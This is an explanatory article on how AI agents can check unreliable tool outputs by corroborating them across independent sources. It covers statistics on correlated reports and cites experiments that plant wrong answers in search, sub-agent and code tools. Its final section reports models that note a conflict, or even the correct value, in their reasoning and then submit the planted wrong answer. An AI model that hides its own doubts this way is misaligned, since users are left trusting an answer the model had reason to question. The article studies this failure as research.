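# Corroboration across multiple sources and tools as a check on unreliable observations

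## What does it mean for an agent to corroborate an observation?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in several steps. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a web search, a code interpreter, a company database or a second language model that takes on part of the job. The agent writes a request, and whatever the tool returns is an observation. An observation can be text, a number, a file, an error or a status message such as "payment sent". The agent reads it, decides on the next call, and eventually gives an answer or takes an action based on what it has read.

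Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that tests of tool use have mostly measured whether an agent picks the right tool and calls it correctly, and have assumed that the tool's output is reliable. In practice, an agent's observations can be wrong, but it can make further observations before it acts. A further observation corroborates a claim if it agrees with the claim and could have disagreed if the claim were false.

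Suppose a user asks an agent for a machinery maker's third-quarter revenue, to put in a spreadsheet that a lender will read. The agent searches the web and opens three pages, one from a business news site, one from a stock data site and one from an investor's blog. All three give $412 million. Each page is a report, meaning one document, message or tool return that states the claim. The agent must now decide whether to enter the figure or look further.

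Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats tool results, search results and the outputs of sub-agents (models to which an agent delegates work) as inputs for Claude to evaluate. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Such prior trust helps an agent choose between a regulator's database and an anonymous blog, but it helps less in judging a claim on which three moderately reliable pages agree.

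### How observations go wrong

Some failures are easy to notice, such as the late responses, server errors and refusals of access included in *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents against faulty tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, when something fails inside a tool, the model receives a result containing the error message. An error is therefore also an observation, and the agent has to interpret it as it would a number.

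Other failures give no sign that anything went wrong. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, examines silent errors, in which the output has the expected format but is wrong. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists tools that return success without having changed anything. In the revenue case, a silent error would be a dollar figure of plausible size, just as a correct answer would be. Whether a second look would expose it depends on how the error arose.

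Random noise is the mildest kind of error. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. For example, a tool that reads figures off a scanned page might occasionally misread a 1 as a 7. A second reading will probably reveal the error, since the tool is unlikely to repeat it.

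A temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, usually clears if the agent waits and tries again. Faults that produce no error message are harder to catch. *AgentCheck* includes an empty result that looks like a successful response, and *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which draws its categories from logs of people using agents, includes truncated data. An agent that gets an empty list of filings may conclude that the company has not reported yet. Calling again later can correct this, but only if the agent has a reason to do so.

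Stale data was once correct but is now out of date. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) describes a stale tool as one that returns the right type of field with a value from an outdated cache (a stored copy kept for speed) or a lagging replica (a second copy of a database that has not caught up). For example, an agent asks for the latest quarter's revenue and gets the second quarter's. Repeating the query immediately will most likely reach the same old copy and return the same number, so the agent needs to check a different copy or the date attached to the value to expose the error.

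Repeating a measurement cannot correct a systematic error, which NIST (1994), the US standards agency, defines as the gap that would remain between the true value and the average of infinitely many measurements made under the same conditions. Teaching notes from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, give the example of an observer who always reads a thermometer from the same wrong angle and gets a value 0.07 degrees too high every time. A second observer, who reads from a different angle each time, gets scattered values, but their average comes closer to the truth. Tools can also make systematic errors. *PlanBench-XL* uses the term "unreliable tool" for one that claims to return the intended field but returns a value from a related one. Such a tool might, for example, return nine months' revenue labeled as revenue for the quarter. An agent can detect this error only by checking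 the value some other way.

Tool results can contain invented information because many tools now have a language model inside them. Yang and colleagues mention search tools that compose an answer from the pages they retrieve, and sub-agents that write reports on delegated tasks. Either can return a figure that no page contains. *AgentRobustBench* cites software bug reports in which the agent's own model wrote the tool's reply, or presented data without having called the tool. Repeating the query may expose an invention by producing a different answer, but a model can also invent the same thing twice, so opening the underlying page is a more reliable check.

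Finally, someone may have falsified the observation on purpose. *AgentCheck* classes a fabricated fact in a tool's output as a security fault, along with hidden instructions. A forger who expects the agent to check can plant the claim in several places. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) call it collusion when distinct outlets coordinate on one false claim without copying one another. A further check exposes the falsification only if it reaches something the forger does not control.

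The agent seldom knows which of these faults it is facing. An incorrect $412 million looks the same whether it is a misread digit, a figure from an old quarter or a lie. So when the agent chooses a check, it is partly guessing what is likely to have gone wrong.

### Three forms of checking

An agent can repeat the same call, use a different tool, or find more sources. In the revenue case, it might reload the news page, query a financial database instead of searching the web, or look for more pages that give the figure.

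Metrology, the science of measurement, makes a similar distinction between repeatability and reproducibility. NIST defines repeatability as how closely results agree when the same observer applies the same procedure with the same instrument, in the same place and within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when some of those conditions change, which can include the principle of measurement, method, observer, instrument, reference standard, location and time. Calling a tool again immediately tests repeatability. Matching answers show that the tool is consistent, but a consistent tool can still be wrong, like the thermometer observer who always read from the same wrong angle.

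Asking a different tool and finding further sources both aim at reproducibility. NIST requires a valid statement of reproducibility to specify what changed, and that condition applies well here. "Checked with a second tool" does not meet it, because the part that could have been wrong may be the same in both tools. Two search tools may query one index, and two data services may buy their numbers from one supplier. Further sources have the same problem, since pages at different web addresses can repeat the same information.

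How the agent handles a mismatch also matters. *AgentCheck* has a case in which two tools return conflicting values, and the agent passes only if it flags the conflict. Disagreement between incompatible values is easier to interpret than agreement, because it shows that at least one value is wrong, though not which one. It also gives the agent a reason to trace the values back towards their origin.

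### Reports and their roots

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a paper on systems of many AI agents, begins with three analysts who all predict that a firm will default on its debts. One has examined the audited accounts, one has payment data from the firm's banks, and one has interviewed its main suppliers. Three other analysts also predict default, with different and detailed arguments that all go back to a single credit-rating report. Both groups supply three reports and might cast the same vote, but the first group has three bodies of evidence behind it and the second has only one.

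A report's evidence root is the original observation, dataset or document that its support ultimately comes from. The rating report is the root for everyone in Bara's second group, however differently they write. Bara summarizes this as "another agent is not another observation". If an agent sends three sub-agents to read the same news page, their three reports share one evidence root.

A second report is most useful when it is conditionally independent of the first. Two reports are conditionally independent if, given the truth, an error in one gives no clue to the error in the other. The definition takes the truth as given because good reports resemble each other simply by being right. Suppose the agent learns for certain that the machinery maker's revenue was $421 million, so the news site's figure of $412 million is wrong. If that error makes it more likely that the stock-data page is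 wrong too, the two pages are not conditionally independent. How much a second report can lower the chance of error depends heavily on conditional independence.

Suppose the company's earnings release gave the figure as $421 million, but a reporter at a news agency accidentally swapped two digits. The business news site printed the agency's story, the stock-data page took its number from the agency's feed, and the blogger copied the news site. All three repeated the wrong number accurately and in good faith. This is a shared upstream error, a mistake in a common origin, index, model or cache that appears in several observations at once.

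All three pages have the release as their evidence root, but the agency introduced the error one step below it. A fresh reading of the release would therefore catch the error, even though it shares that root. Bara notes more generally that a second report can still be useful when it shares a root with the first, since two readers can extract different things from one document. A second reading cannot catch a mistake in the release itself. For that, the agent would need evidence with another root, such as the bank data or the supplier interviews of Bara's first group.

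Whether the agent needs to go that far depends on what the user asked. The release is enough to show what revenue the company reported. If the lender wants to know how much the company actually took in, the release is only one piece of evidence, and the company that wrote it has an interest in the answer.

### The two-source rule

Journalists have long dealt with this problem, usually by seeking two sources before they publish. According to Robertson's *A Source of Embarrassment* (1997), the rule became famous through Watergate and has been standard procedure at many newspapers since. The basic rule in the BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures* is that a story should have two independent sources. Metales and colleagues note that newsrooms applying the rule count independent sources, not publications, so a wire story in a dozen papers counts once. Reuters' *Standards & Values* handbook forbids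 its journalists to cite "sources" in the plural when they have only one, and the Center for News Literacy's *Multiple sources are better than single sources* warns that corroboration takes more than a large number of sources.

The BBC's exceptions follow the same logic. An Associated Press report on a White House statement may stand alone, which makes sense if the question is what the White House stated. But when the Press Association, a British agency, appears to have taken a story from a local newspaper, the guidance is that editors should wait until they have confirmed the facts or obtained additional quotes, because publication by the BBC would give the story extra credibility. Such an agency story puts a respected name on the local paper's claim but may add no evidence for it.

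Two sources can agree and both be wrong. In January 2011 NPR, the American public radio network, falsely reported that Representative Gabrielle Giffords had died after a shooting. In WNYC Studios' *The Rush to Report*, NPR's executive editor for news, Dick Meyer, explained that the information came from the local sheriff's office and that a source in a congressional office had confirmed it. A former NPR ombudsman complained to Poynter (2011), a journalism institute, that NPR had not asked either source, "How do you know that?" Without an answer, the newsroom could not tell whether the two sources had learned of the death independently or were repeating a rumour. The Online News Association's *Accuracy*, a guide for newsrooms, calls this the key question that many reporters fail to ask.

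Robertson describes a different kind of failure. In 1997 the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported that the prosecutor Kenneth Starr had staged mock trials of Bill and Hillary Clinton, all ending in acquittal. The paper had two sources for many parts of the story but only one for the mock trials, and that source was passing on second-hand information. The managing editor later explained that three or four other items had checked out, so the paper "let our guard down a bit and used the whole thing". Corroborating some claims in a document does not corroborate the rest. An agent that has confirmed the machinery maker's name, its chief executive and the date of its results still hasn't confirmed the revenue.

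Software developers have begun to borrow the rule. Stack Overflow's *What can 500 years of journalism teach developers about AI trustworthiness?* proposes that an AI system should check whether more than one retrieved document independently supports a claim before stating it with high confidence, and suggests a configurable minimum number of sources. Checking that sources are independent is harder to program than counting them, and a system that only counted documents would accept the three revenue pages under a two-source minimum.

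### Agreement and corroboration

An agent can tell by reading three pages that they give the same figure, but whether they corroborate it depends on what each page would have shown if the figure had been wrong.

If the agency's reporter had typed 398, the feed would have carried 398 and the stock-data page would have shown it. The page's match with the news site therefore gives no protection against the agency's mistakes. The match does make it unlikely that the news site garbled the agency's number when it printed the story. The blog does not provide even this check, because the blogger copied from the news site and would have copied a garbled number too.

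The blog would have been the most valuable of the three pages if the blogger had taken the number directly from the earnings release. It would then have shown $421 million, and the agent would have investigated the conflict. If the release had really said $412 million, the blog's agreement would have been useful evidence, because the blog would have shown a different number if the release had. But the agent would see the same matching figure whether or not the blogger had checked the release. Wording doesn't settle whether sources are independent either. Bara observes that independent evidence can produce nearly identical reports, while summaries and translations of a single source can appear unrelated.

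Reuters advises its reporters to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. For the agent, this means choosing the next source by how likely it is to contradict the number. The earnings release, which the agent has not opened yet, has a good chance of doing so, while a fourth page that draws on the same agency has almost none.

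## How much does a second observation reduce error?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how much an agreeing report raises the probability of a claim. It multiplies the odds on the claim by how often such a report would appear if the claim were true, divided by how often it would appear if the claim were false. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1.

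### Independent reports and copies

Suppose the lender only wants to know whether the machinery maker's revenue rose or fell over the year. Before looking anything up, the agent thinks the two are equally likely, so the odds on a rise are 1 to 1. It then opens a page that reports a rise. Sources of this kind get such questions right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so the odds become 7 to 3 and the probability of a rise becomes 0.7.

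A second page, equally accurate and conditionally independent of the first, also reports a rise. Because of this independence, the agent can multiply the odds by 7/3 again. The odds are now 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58, or 0.845, so the chance of error has fallen from 30% to about 16%. A third such page would raise the probability to 0.927. But if the second page is only a copy of the first, it reports a rise whenever the first does, whether or not the first is right. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.7.

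The probability that a corroborated claim is true also depends on how likely it was to begin with. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is only a 5% chance that a company's revenue tripled in a year. One report with 70% accuracy raises the probability to 11%, and a second independent one raises it to 22%, so the claim is still probably false after two sources have agreed on it. Four such reports are needed to pass 50%. A two-source rule therefore protects much less against error when a claim is surprising than when it is ordinary.

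Now suppose a third page, as accurate as the other two and independent of them, reports that revenue fell. The agent multiplies the odds by 3/7, which cancels one of the earlier reports and takes the probability of a rise from 0.845 back to 0.7. Among equally accurate independent reports, only the difference between the number for and the number against matters, so ten for and nine against give the same probability as one for and none against. A more accurate report can outweigh several weaker ones. If the third page is instead from a source that is right 90% of the time, the probability of a rise drops to 0.38.

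Copied sources mislead most when sources disagree. If ten pages that copied one another report a rise and one independent page reports a fall, there is really only one source on each side, and the probability of a rise is 0.5. An agent that counted all eleven pages as independent would see a majority of nine for the rise and be more than 99.9% sure of it.

Agreement on a number is usually stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong numbers can differ from each other. Suppose ten revenue figures are equally likely at the start, and a wrong page is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones. If two independent pages, each 70% accurate, agree on a figure, it is 98% likely to be right, compared with 84.5% for a yes-or-no question. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist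 Theories of Epistemic Justification*. He compared agreement among false witnesses to drawing the one white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row. In practice, some wrong figures are more likely than others. Two readers who independently mistake the nine-month column for the quarterly one will report the same wrong number, and the more common such a mistake is, the closer the probability falls to 84.5%.

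Lewis also held that agreement helps only if each report has some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story even if none had any initial credibility. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that if the reports are conditionally independent and each alone leaves the probability unchanged, then all of them together do too, because each multiplies the odds by 1. But ten independent reports that agree, each right only 55% of the time, raise a probability of 50% to 88%.

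Not everyone accepts Olsson's definitions. Michael Huemer, who had published an earlier argument for the same conclusion, later decided that both premises captured the disputed ideas poorly. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original definitions are still in general use, and they are the practical ones for an agent. Ten promotional pages that would announce record growth in any year provide no evidence of it, even if ten people wrote them separately.

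### When the source's reliability is in doubt

Unlike in the cases so far, an agent usually doesn't know how accurate its sources are, so their agreement is also evidence of their accuracy. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compare a second positive result from the same instrument with one from an independent instrument of the same kind. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or gives a positive result with a fixed probability, whatever the truth. They find that a second positive result raises confidence in both cases, but sometimes raises it more when it comes from the same instrument.

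Suppose a tool has a 30% chance of being reliable, and a useless tool says yes 10% of the time whether or not the claim is true. If a reliable tool is always right, a single yes raises the probability of an even-odds claim to 84%. A second yes raises it to 96.5% if it comes from a different tool and 97.8% if it comes from the same one. The same tool does better here because a useless tool would rarely say yes twice, so the repeat makes it much more likely that the tool is reliable. If useless tools say yes half the time, a second yes from a different tool does better, giving 78% compared with 73% from the same tool. In general, a second yes from a different tool is stronger evidence when the chance that a tool is useless, multiplied by the chance that a useless tool says no, is below one half.

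The advantage of repeating an observation in this model depends on the assumption that a useless instrument produces a fresh random answer every time. That assumption often fails for software. For example, if a tool's cache is outdated, its second yes is only a copy of the first.

Bovens and Hartmann also describe a case in which further agreement lowers confidence. Suppose an agent looks for indirect signs that a company's revenue rose, such as new hiring and new premises, and asks one tool about both. The tool has a 20% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it says yes 90% of the time regardless of the facts. Each sign appears in 30% of companies whose revenue rose and 10% of the others. The first yes raises the probability that revenue rose from 50% to 51.3%, but the second lowers it to 50.6%, because repeated yes answers make it more likely that the tool is unreliable. The drop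 is tiny with these numbers.

### Several readings of one source

Many sets of reports are only partly independent. Two sub-agents that read the same document both pick up its mistakes, but each also makes its own, which the other may not repeat. Bara models this by splitting a report's error into two parts.

Suppose the machinery maker hasn't published its results yet, and the agent has to estimate its revenue from a log of machines shipped. It sends several sub-agents to read the log. The log omits some sales and includes some orders that customers later cancelled, so even a perfect reading would miss the true revenue by some amount, called the root error. The variance of this error, the average of its square, is s. Each sub-agent also misreads entries or adds them up wrongly, which introduces a reading error with variance v. For now, assume that the sub-agents' reading errors are unrelated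 to each other, and that both kinds of error follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero.

With m equally accurate reports, the best the agent can do is to average them. The root error is the same in every report, so averaging leaves it untouched, with variance s. The reading errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is v/m. The average therefore has an error variance of s + v/m. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is

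precision = 1/(s + v/m) = m/(v + ms).

As m grows, v/m shrinks towards zero and the precision approaches 1/s, the precision of a perfect reading of the log. More sub-agents can bring the agent closer to what the log contains, but they cannot correct errors in the log.

If the root error is typically $3 million (s = 9) and the reading error is typically about $4.6 million (v = 21), a single report is typically off by $5.5 million. The average of ten reports from the same log is typically off by $3.3 million, and adding more reports from that log can't bring the error below $3 million. If the ten sub-agents had used ten unrelated records of the same quality, the typical error of their average would have been $1.7 million. With one log, the tenth report adds only about a tenth as much precision as the second.

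If v is zero, every sub-agent reads the log perfectly and returns the same figure, so the first report is already as accurate as repeated readings can make it. More accurate reading therefore improves the first report but reduces how much a second reading can help.

The ceiling is a case of the data-processing inequality in information theory, under which nothing computed from a source alone can contain more information about the world than the source does. Bara calls his version the no-minting principle, because summaries, translations and critiques of a document cannot add new evidence. He makes an exception for a language model that paraphrases a document, since it may correct the document using something it learned in training. The paraphrase then contains evidence from outside the document.

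### The effective number of reports

The effective number of reports turns the loss of precision into a count. It is the number of independent reports, each as accurate as the ones the agent has, that would give the same precision. Independent reports with error variance s + v have a combined precision of n/(s + v) when there are n of them. Setting this equal to m/(v + ms) and solving for n gives

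effective number = m/(1 + r(m − 1)), where r = s/(s + v).

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two reports, and also the share of each report's error variance that comes from the root. In the shipping-log example, r is 9/30, or 0.3, so ten reports are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7 independent ones. As the number of reports m grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so readings of this log can never be worth more than about 3.3 independent reports.

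| Correlation r | 2 reports | 5 reports | 10 reports | 32 reports | No limit on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Bara traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble one another. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler studied decision makers who consult several experts. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". Winkler's earlier model, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), showed that the combined answer is quite sensitive to the dependence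 between sources. For example, by the table's figures, an agent that assumes r is 0.1 when it is really 0.3 will credit ten reports with nearly twice the evidence they carry.

Human experts' judgements can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The paper also cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If the *Time* forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.60, the thirteen would have been worth 1.6 independent forecasters. But competent forecasters also agree because their forecasts all track the true values, so their errors may be less correlated than their forecasts.

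Reading errors can be correlated too. Ten sub-agents running on one language model may all misread the same ambiguous column heading. If the correlation between the reading errors of any two reports is g, averaging doesn't remove the shared part of the reading error, just as it doesn't remove the root error. The ceiling on precision drops from 1/s to 1/(s + gv). In the shipping-log example, a g of 0.72 would lower the maximum value of any number of readings from 3.3 independent reports to 1.2. Prompting the sub-agents differently helps only if it changes the errors they share.

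Sources with separate roots may still not be independent. Bara points out that two datasets can sample the same population, and that separate sensors can pick up the same environmental noise. Shipping logs from two different warehouses would both mislead the agent if the company had told all its warehouses to record orders before dispatching them. The formula also assumes that all reports are equally accurate and equally correlated, which is seldom true of web pages, so an effective number of 2.7 is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem.

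### Juries that see the same evidence

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions also has a ceiling. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely than not to be right and that jurors err independently given the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors observe the evidence presented in court rather than the crime itself, and that this evidence can be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene.

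Dietrich and List ask the reader to imagine knowing that a defendant is guilty and then learning that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The reader would naturally infer that the evidence is badly misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote the same way. But Condorcet assumed that votes are independent given the truth, which would make the first ten votes useless for predicting the eleventh once the defendant's guilt is known. In Dietrich and List's model, votes are instead independent given the evidence, and each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As jurors are added, the probability of a correct majority then approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

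The same limit applies to how much confidence a unanimous vote justifies. Suppose the starting odds are even, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each reader interprets it correctly 70% of the time. If three readers all vote "guilty", the probability of guilt is 84%. With five it is 89%, and with more it approaches 90% but never reaches it. Treating ten unanimous readers as independent would give 99.9%. Dietrich and List note that if a court requires more certainty than the evidence can supply, even unanimity in a "ten-million-member jury" is insufficient for conviction.

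An agent that has twenty sub-agents judge whether a document shows a rise in revenue can learn very reliably what the document suggests, but their agreement doesn't show that the document is accurate.

### Why the reports alone can't settle it

An agent that knew r could apply the formula, but Bara proves that an agent cannot in general work out the right discount from the reports alone.

The proof uses the yes-or-no question from earlier. The agent has two reports, both of a rise, and knows that each is right with probability 0.7. If the second report is a copy, the correct probability of a rise is 0.7. If it is independent, the correct probability is 0.845. The agent has the same input in both situations, so any fixed rule must give the same answer in both. The correct answers are 0.145 apart, so the rule's answer must be wrong by at least half that, about 0.072, in one of the situations.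 Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two situations must still add up to at least 0.145.

For reports with accuracy p strictly between 1/2 and 1, the correct answers are p and p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), and the smallest worst-case error any rule can achieve is half the gap between them. Bara's proof assumes that the rule is given p. The task would be harder for an agent that also had to estimate how accurate its sources were.

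An agent can treat agreement as evidence of copying, because copies always agree, while two independent reports that are each 70% accurate agree only 58% of the time. If the agent initially thought copying and independence were equally likely, agreement should raise its probability of copying to 63%, and its probability of a rise should be about 75%. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on a prior estimate of how common copying is, which the two reports can't provide. It is also too high if the second report is a copy and too low if it is independent.

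A long record helps somewhat more, since two sources that are each 70% accurate but agree on five hundred questions in a row are clearly not independent. But this test requires knowing their accuracy, and therefore having some questions with known answers. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, consider the case with unlimited data but no known answers. They suppose that the truth affects the outputs of several AI agents only through a shared representation, as might happen with agents built on similar models. The pattern of agreement among the outputs is then the same whether or not the representation tracks the truth, so no statistic of the outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. Adding agents doesn't remove the errors that the representation causes.

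In one worked example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120 of them. Without the experts' verdicts, the recommendations would fit an acceptance rate of zero or 100% just as well as the actual 60%, unless one assumes that the reviewers err independently. Statistical methods can estimate each reviewer's error rate from patterns of agreement, but they measure errors against whatever the reviewers have in common. They assume that this common factor is the truth, and the reviewers' outputs can't test that assumption.

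### Counting readings in an experiment

Bara tested the shared-root model with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The language model had to work out fictional companies' total quarterly revenue from short memos. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth on an earlier quarter. True revenue varied around 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and the total implied by a memo differed from the true figure by a random error with a standard deviation of 50. Because the companies were fictional, the language model could not have learned their revenue in training, and its guesses from a company's name alone were useless.

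For each of 300 companies, Bara collected up to 32 revenue estimates from the same memo and combined them into an interval meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. One method treated the estimates as independent, and its interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of cases with one estimate but only 26.3% with 32. The extra estimates barely improved accuracy, but the method kept narrowing the interval as if they had, until the typical error was about 5.5 times what the method implied.

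A second method used the shared-root formula and did far better, with coverage between 85% and 94%. It still fell short of 95% because it assumed independent reading errors, when the model tended to make the same mistake each time it read a given memo. Using 100 other companies, Bara estimated the correlation between its reading errors at about 0.72. On his estimates, no number of readings of one memo could be equivalent to more than about 1.2 independent reports, compared with 3.0 if reading errors were independent. Consistent with this, going from one estimate to 32 cut the error variance by only 18%. When Bara built the correlation into the formula, coverage rose to between 94.0% and 95.3%. This result is weaker evidence than the main comparison because he chose to test the correction only after seeing the simpler formula fail, although he estimated the correction's settings from separate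 data.

Bara tested whether shared evidence was causing the overconfidence by keeping the number of estimates at 16 and varying the number of memos behind them. When all 16 came from one memo, the method that assumed independence covered the truth in 40.0% of cases, compared with 86.0% for the shared-root method. When each estimate came from its own memo, both methods covered the truth in 92.7% of cases.

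Another part of the experiment examined the shortcut of treating similar-looking reports as duplicates. Bara gave each report a written rationale from a set of templates, without changing its revenue estimate. The rationales in a group of four were either similar or different, and, independently of that, the four reports came from either one memo or four. A program then grouped the reports by the similarity of their rationales and used the number of groups as a stand-in for the number of separate pieces of evidence.

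Changing the wording moved the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four moved it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Dissimilar wording led the program to treat readings of one memo as separate evidence, and its coverage of the truth fell by 12.5 percentage points. Adjusting the similarity required to merge two rationales did not solve the problem, because at every setting the program either split at least 84.6% of the same-memo pairs with dissimilar wording or merged at least 84.6% of the different-memo pairs with similar wording.

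Bara designed the wording test as an artificial stress test, so it doesn't show how often similar wording misleads on real web pages, where copied wording may be a useful clue. The experiment also used only one small model and one kind of memo, and much of the reading error came from unreliable arithmetic. A stronger model would make fewer arithmetic errors, which would improve each estimate. But its repeated readings of one memo would also be closer to exact copies, and treating them as independent would still produce false confidence. The experiment didn't test how language models themselves weigh reports that share a source, because Bara's formulas combined the reports.

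### The opposite mistake

An agent can avoid exaggerating the evidence by counting all reports with a common origin as one report, because a group of equally accurate reports is never worth less than one of them. Engineers use a similarly cautious method, called covariance intersection, to combine sensor readings whose correlations are unknown. It avoids overstating precision whatever the correlation is.

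But counting all reports from the same source as one discards evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, ten reports are worth 2.7 independent ones. A second reading adds about half as much as an independent report would, and whether that justifies another call depends on the call's price and on how serious an error would be. The rule would also ignore new information from the same source. If one sub-agent takes the quarter's total from a company's accounts, and another finds a footnote in those accounts explaining that the total includes a business the company has since sold, the rule would give the second report no weight.

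How much the rule loses depends on whether the errors lie mainly in the source (s) or in the reading (v). When an agent reads a badly scanned table in a reliable filing, s is small and v is large, so independent readings of the same table help a lot. When the table is a clean spreadsheet of doubtful figures, s is large and v is close to zero, so the agent should look for other evidence instead.

The value of s for a document depends on the question. If we want to know what revenue the machinery maker reported, s is zero for the earnings release, so there is no ceiling and each further reading counts in full, provided the readers don't make the same mistakes. But s is above zero if we want to know how much money actually came in, and even ten perfect readings of the release wouldn't change s.

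## Do agents check doubtful tool results without being told to?

A second observation reduces error only if the agent makes it and acts on it. Yang and colleagues gave 14 language models tools that returned plausible wrong answers, and did not tell the models to check them. For each tool, the models repeated the wrong answer in more than a third of cases on average, and for web search the figure was about two thirds. The models had shown signs of doubt in many of the cases where they repeated a wrong answer.

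### How the researchers planted wrong answers

For web search, the models answered 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labeled by how quickly their answers change. An agent could search repeatedly with its own queries, and each search returned up to five results from the live web. Before the agent saw them, another language model rewrote them to give a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. In the main condition, the wrong answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. For example, an agent checking who the German chancellor was would read that it was Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. In other conditions, the wrong answer was an invented name or the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11".

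The sub-agent's task was to summarize papers and novels that the agent couldn't read. The agent received a five-sentence summary of each, in which the researchers had replaced one main claim with a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described that design as using convolution instead of attention.

The third tool, a code executor, ran programs that the agent wrote to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

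The adoption rate is how often an agent's final answer repeats the planted content when that content has reached the agent. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, because tools exist to supply what a model doesn't know. The override rate is therefore more informative, since it is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
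|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages for plausible wrong answers, and the models differed widely. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the wrong output on 60.2% of those it could solve. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted the wrong output on 4.7% of the problems it could solve. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered web search results.

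The agents rejected many implausible results. They adopted unrelated search answers in only 12.6% of cases. They adopted the code executor's output 56.3% of the time when it had the right sign, compared with 14.7% when the sign was reversed.

Across six models, agents also adopted wrong calculations less often when the user stated the number in the prompt (1.8%) than when a tool returned the same number (40.2%). However, the two conditions differed in other ways. The tool prompt included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem, which may have discouraged the agent from relying on its own arithmetic.

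Stronger models also had this problem. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. The override rates are imprecise because each model answered each question only once without the tool. For Sonnet 5, the 95% interval is 14% to 55%. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) found that larger models deferred more to a classification tool, with agreement rising from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion. But those models are all small, and agreement includes cases where the tool was right.

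Yang and colleagues also tested six models on 54 problems that combined tools. The models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results, but when both returned wrong results it fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent supplying the fact and 19.8% with web search supplying it. Using two tools gave little protection because each did a different part of the task and neither checked the other's result.

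Adoption was highest, at 94.7%, when agents used a sub-agent's report to answer four-choice questions about a long document. The override rate was 91.9%, but the models got only 40.3% of these questions right without the report, so some of the correct answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

Many agents seem to have noticed that something was wrong. With the code executor, nearly every model made more calls when the results were wrong than when they were right. The increase was smaller with web search.

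The models' reasoning gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a wrong calculation, its final reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the correct value 73.0% of the time. For the larger Qwen3-235B-Think, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. Some of the conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting, but a model writing down the correct value and then submitting the wrong one is harder to explain.

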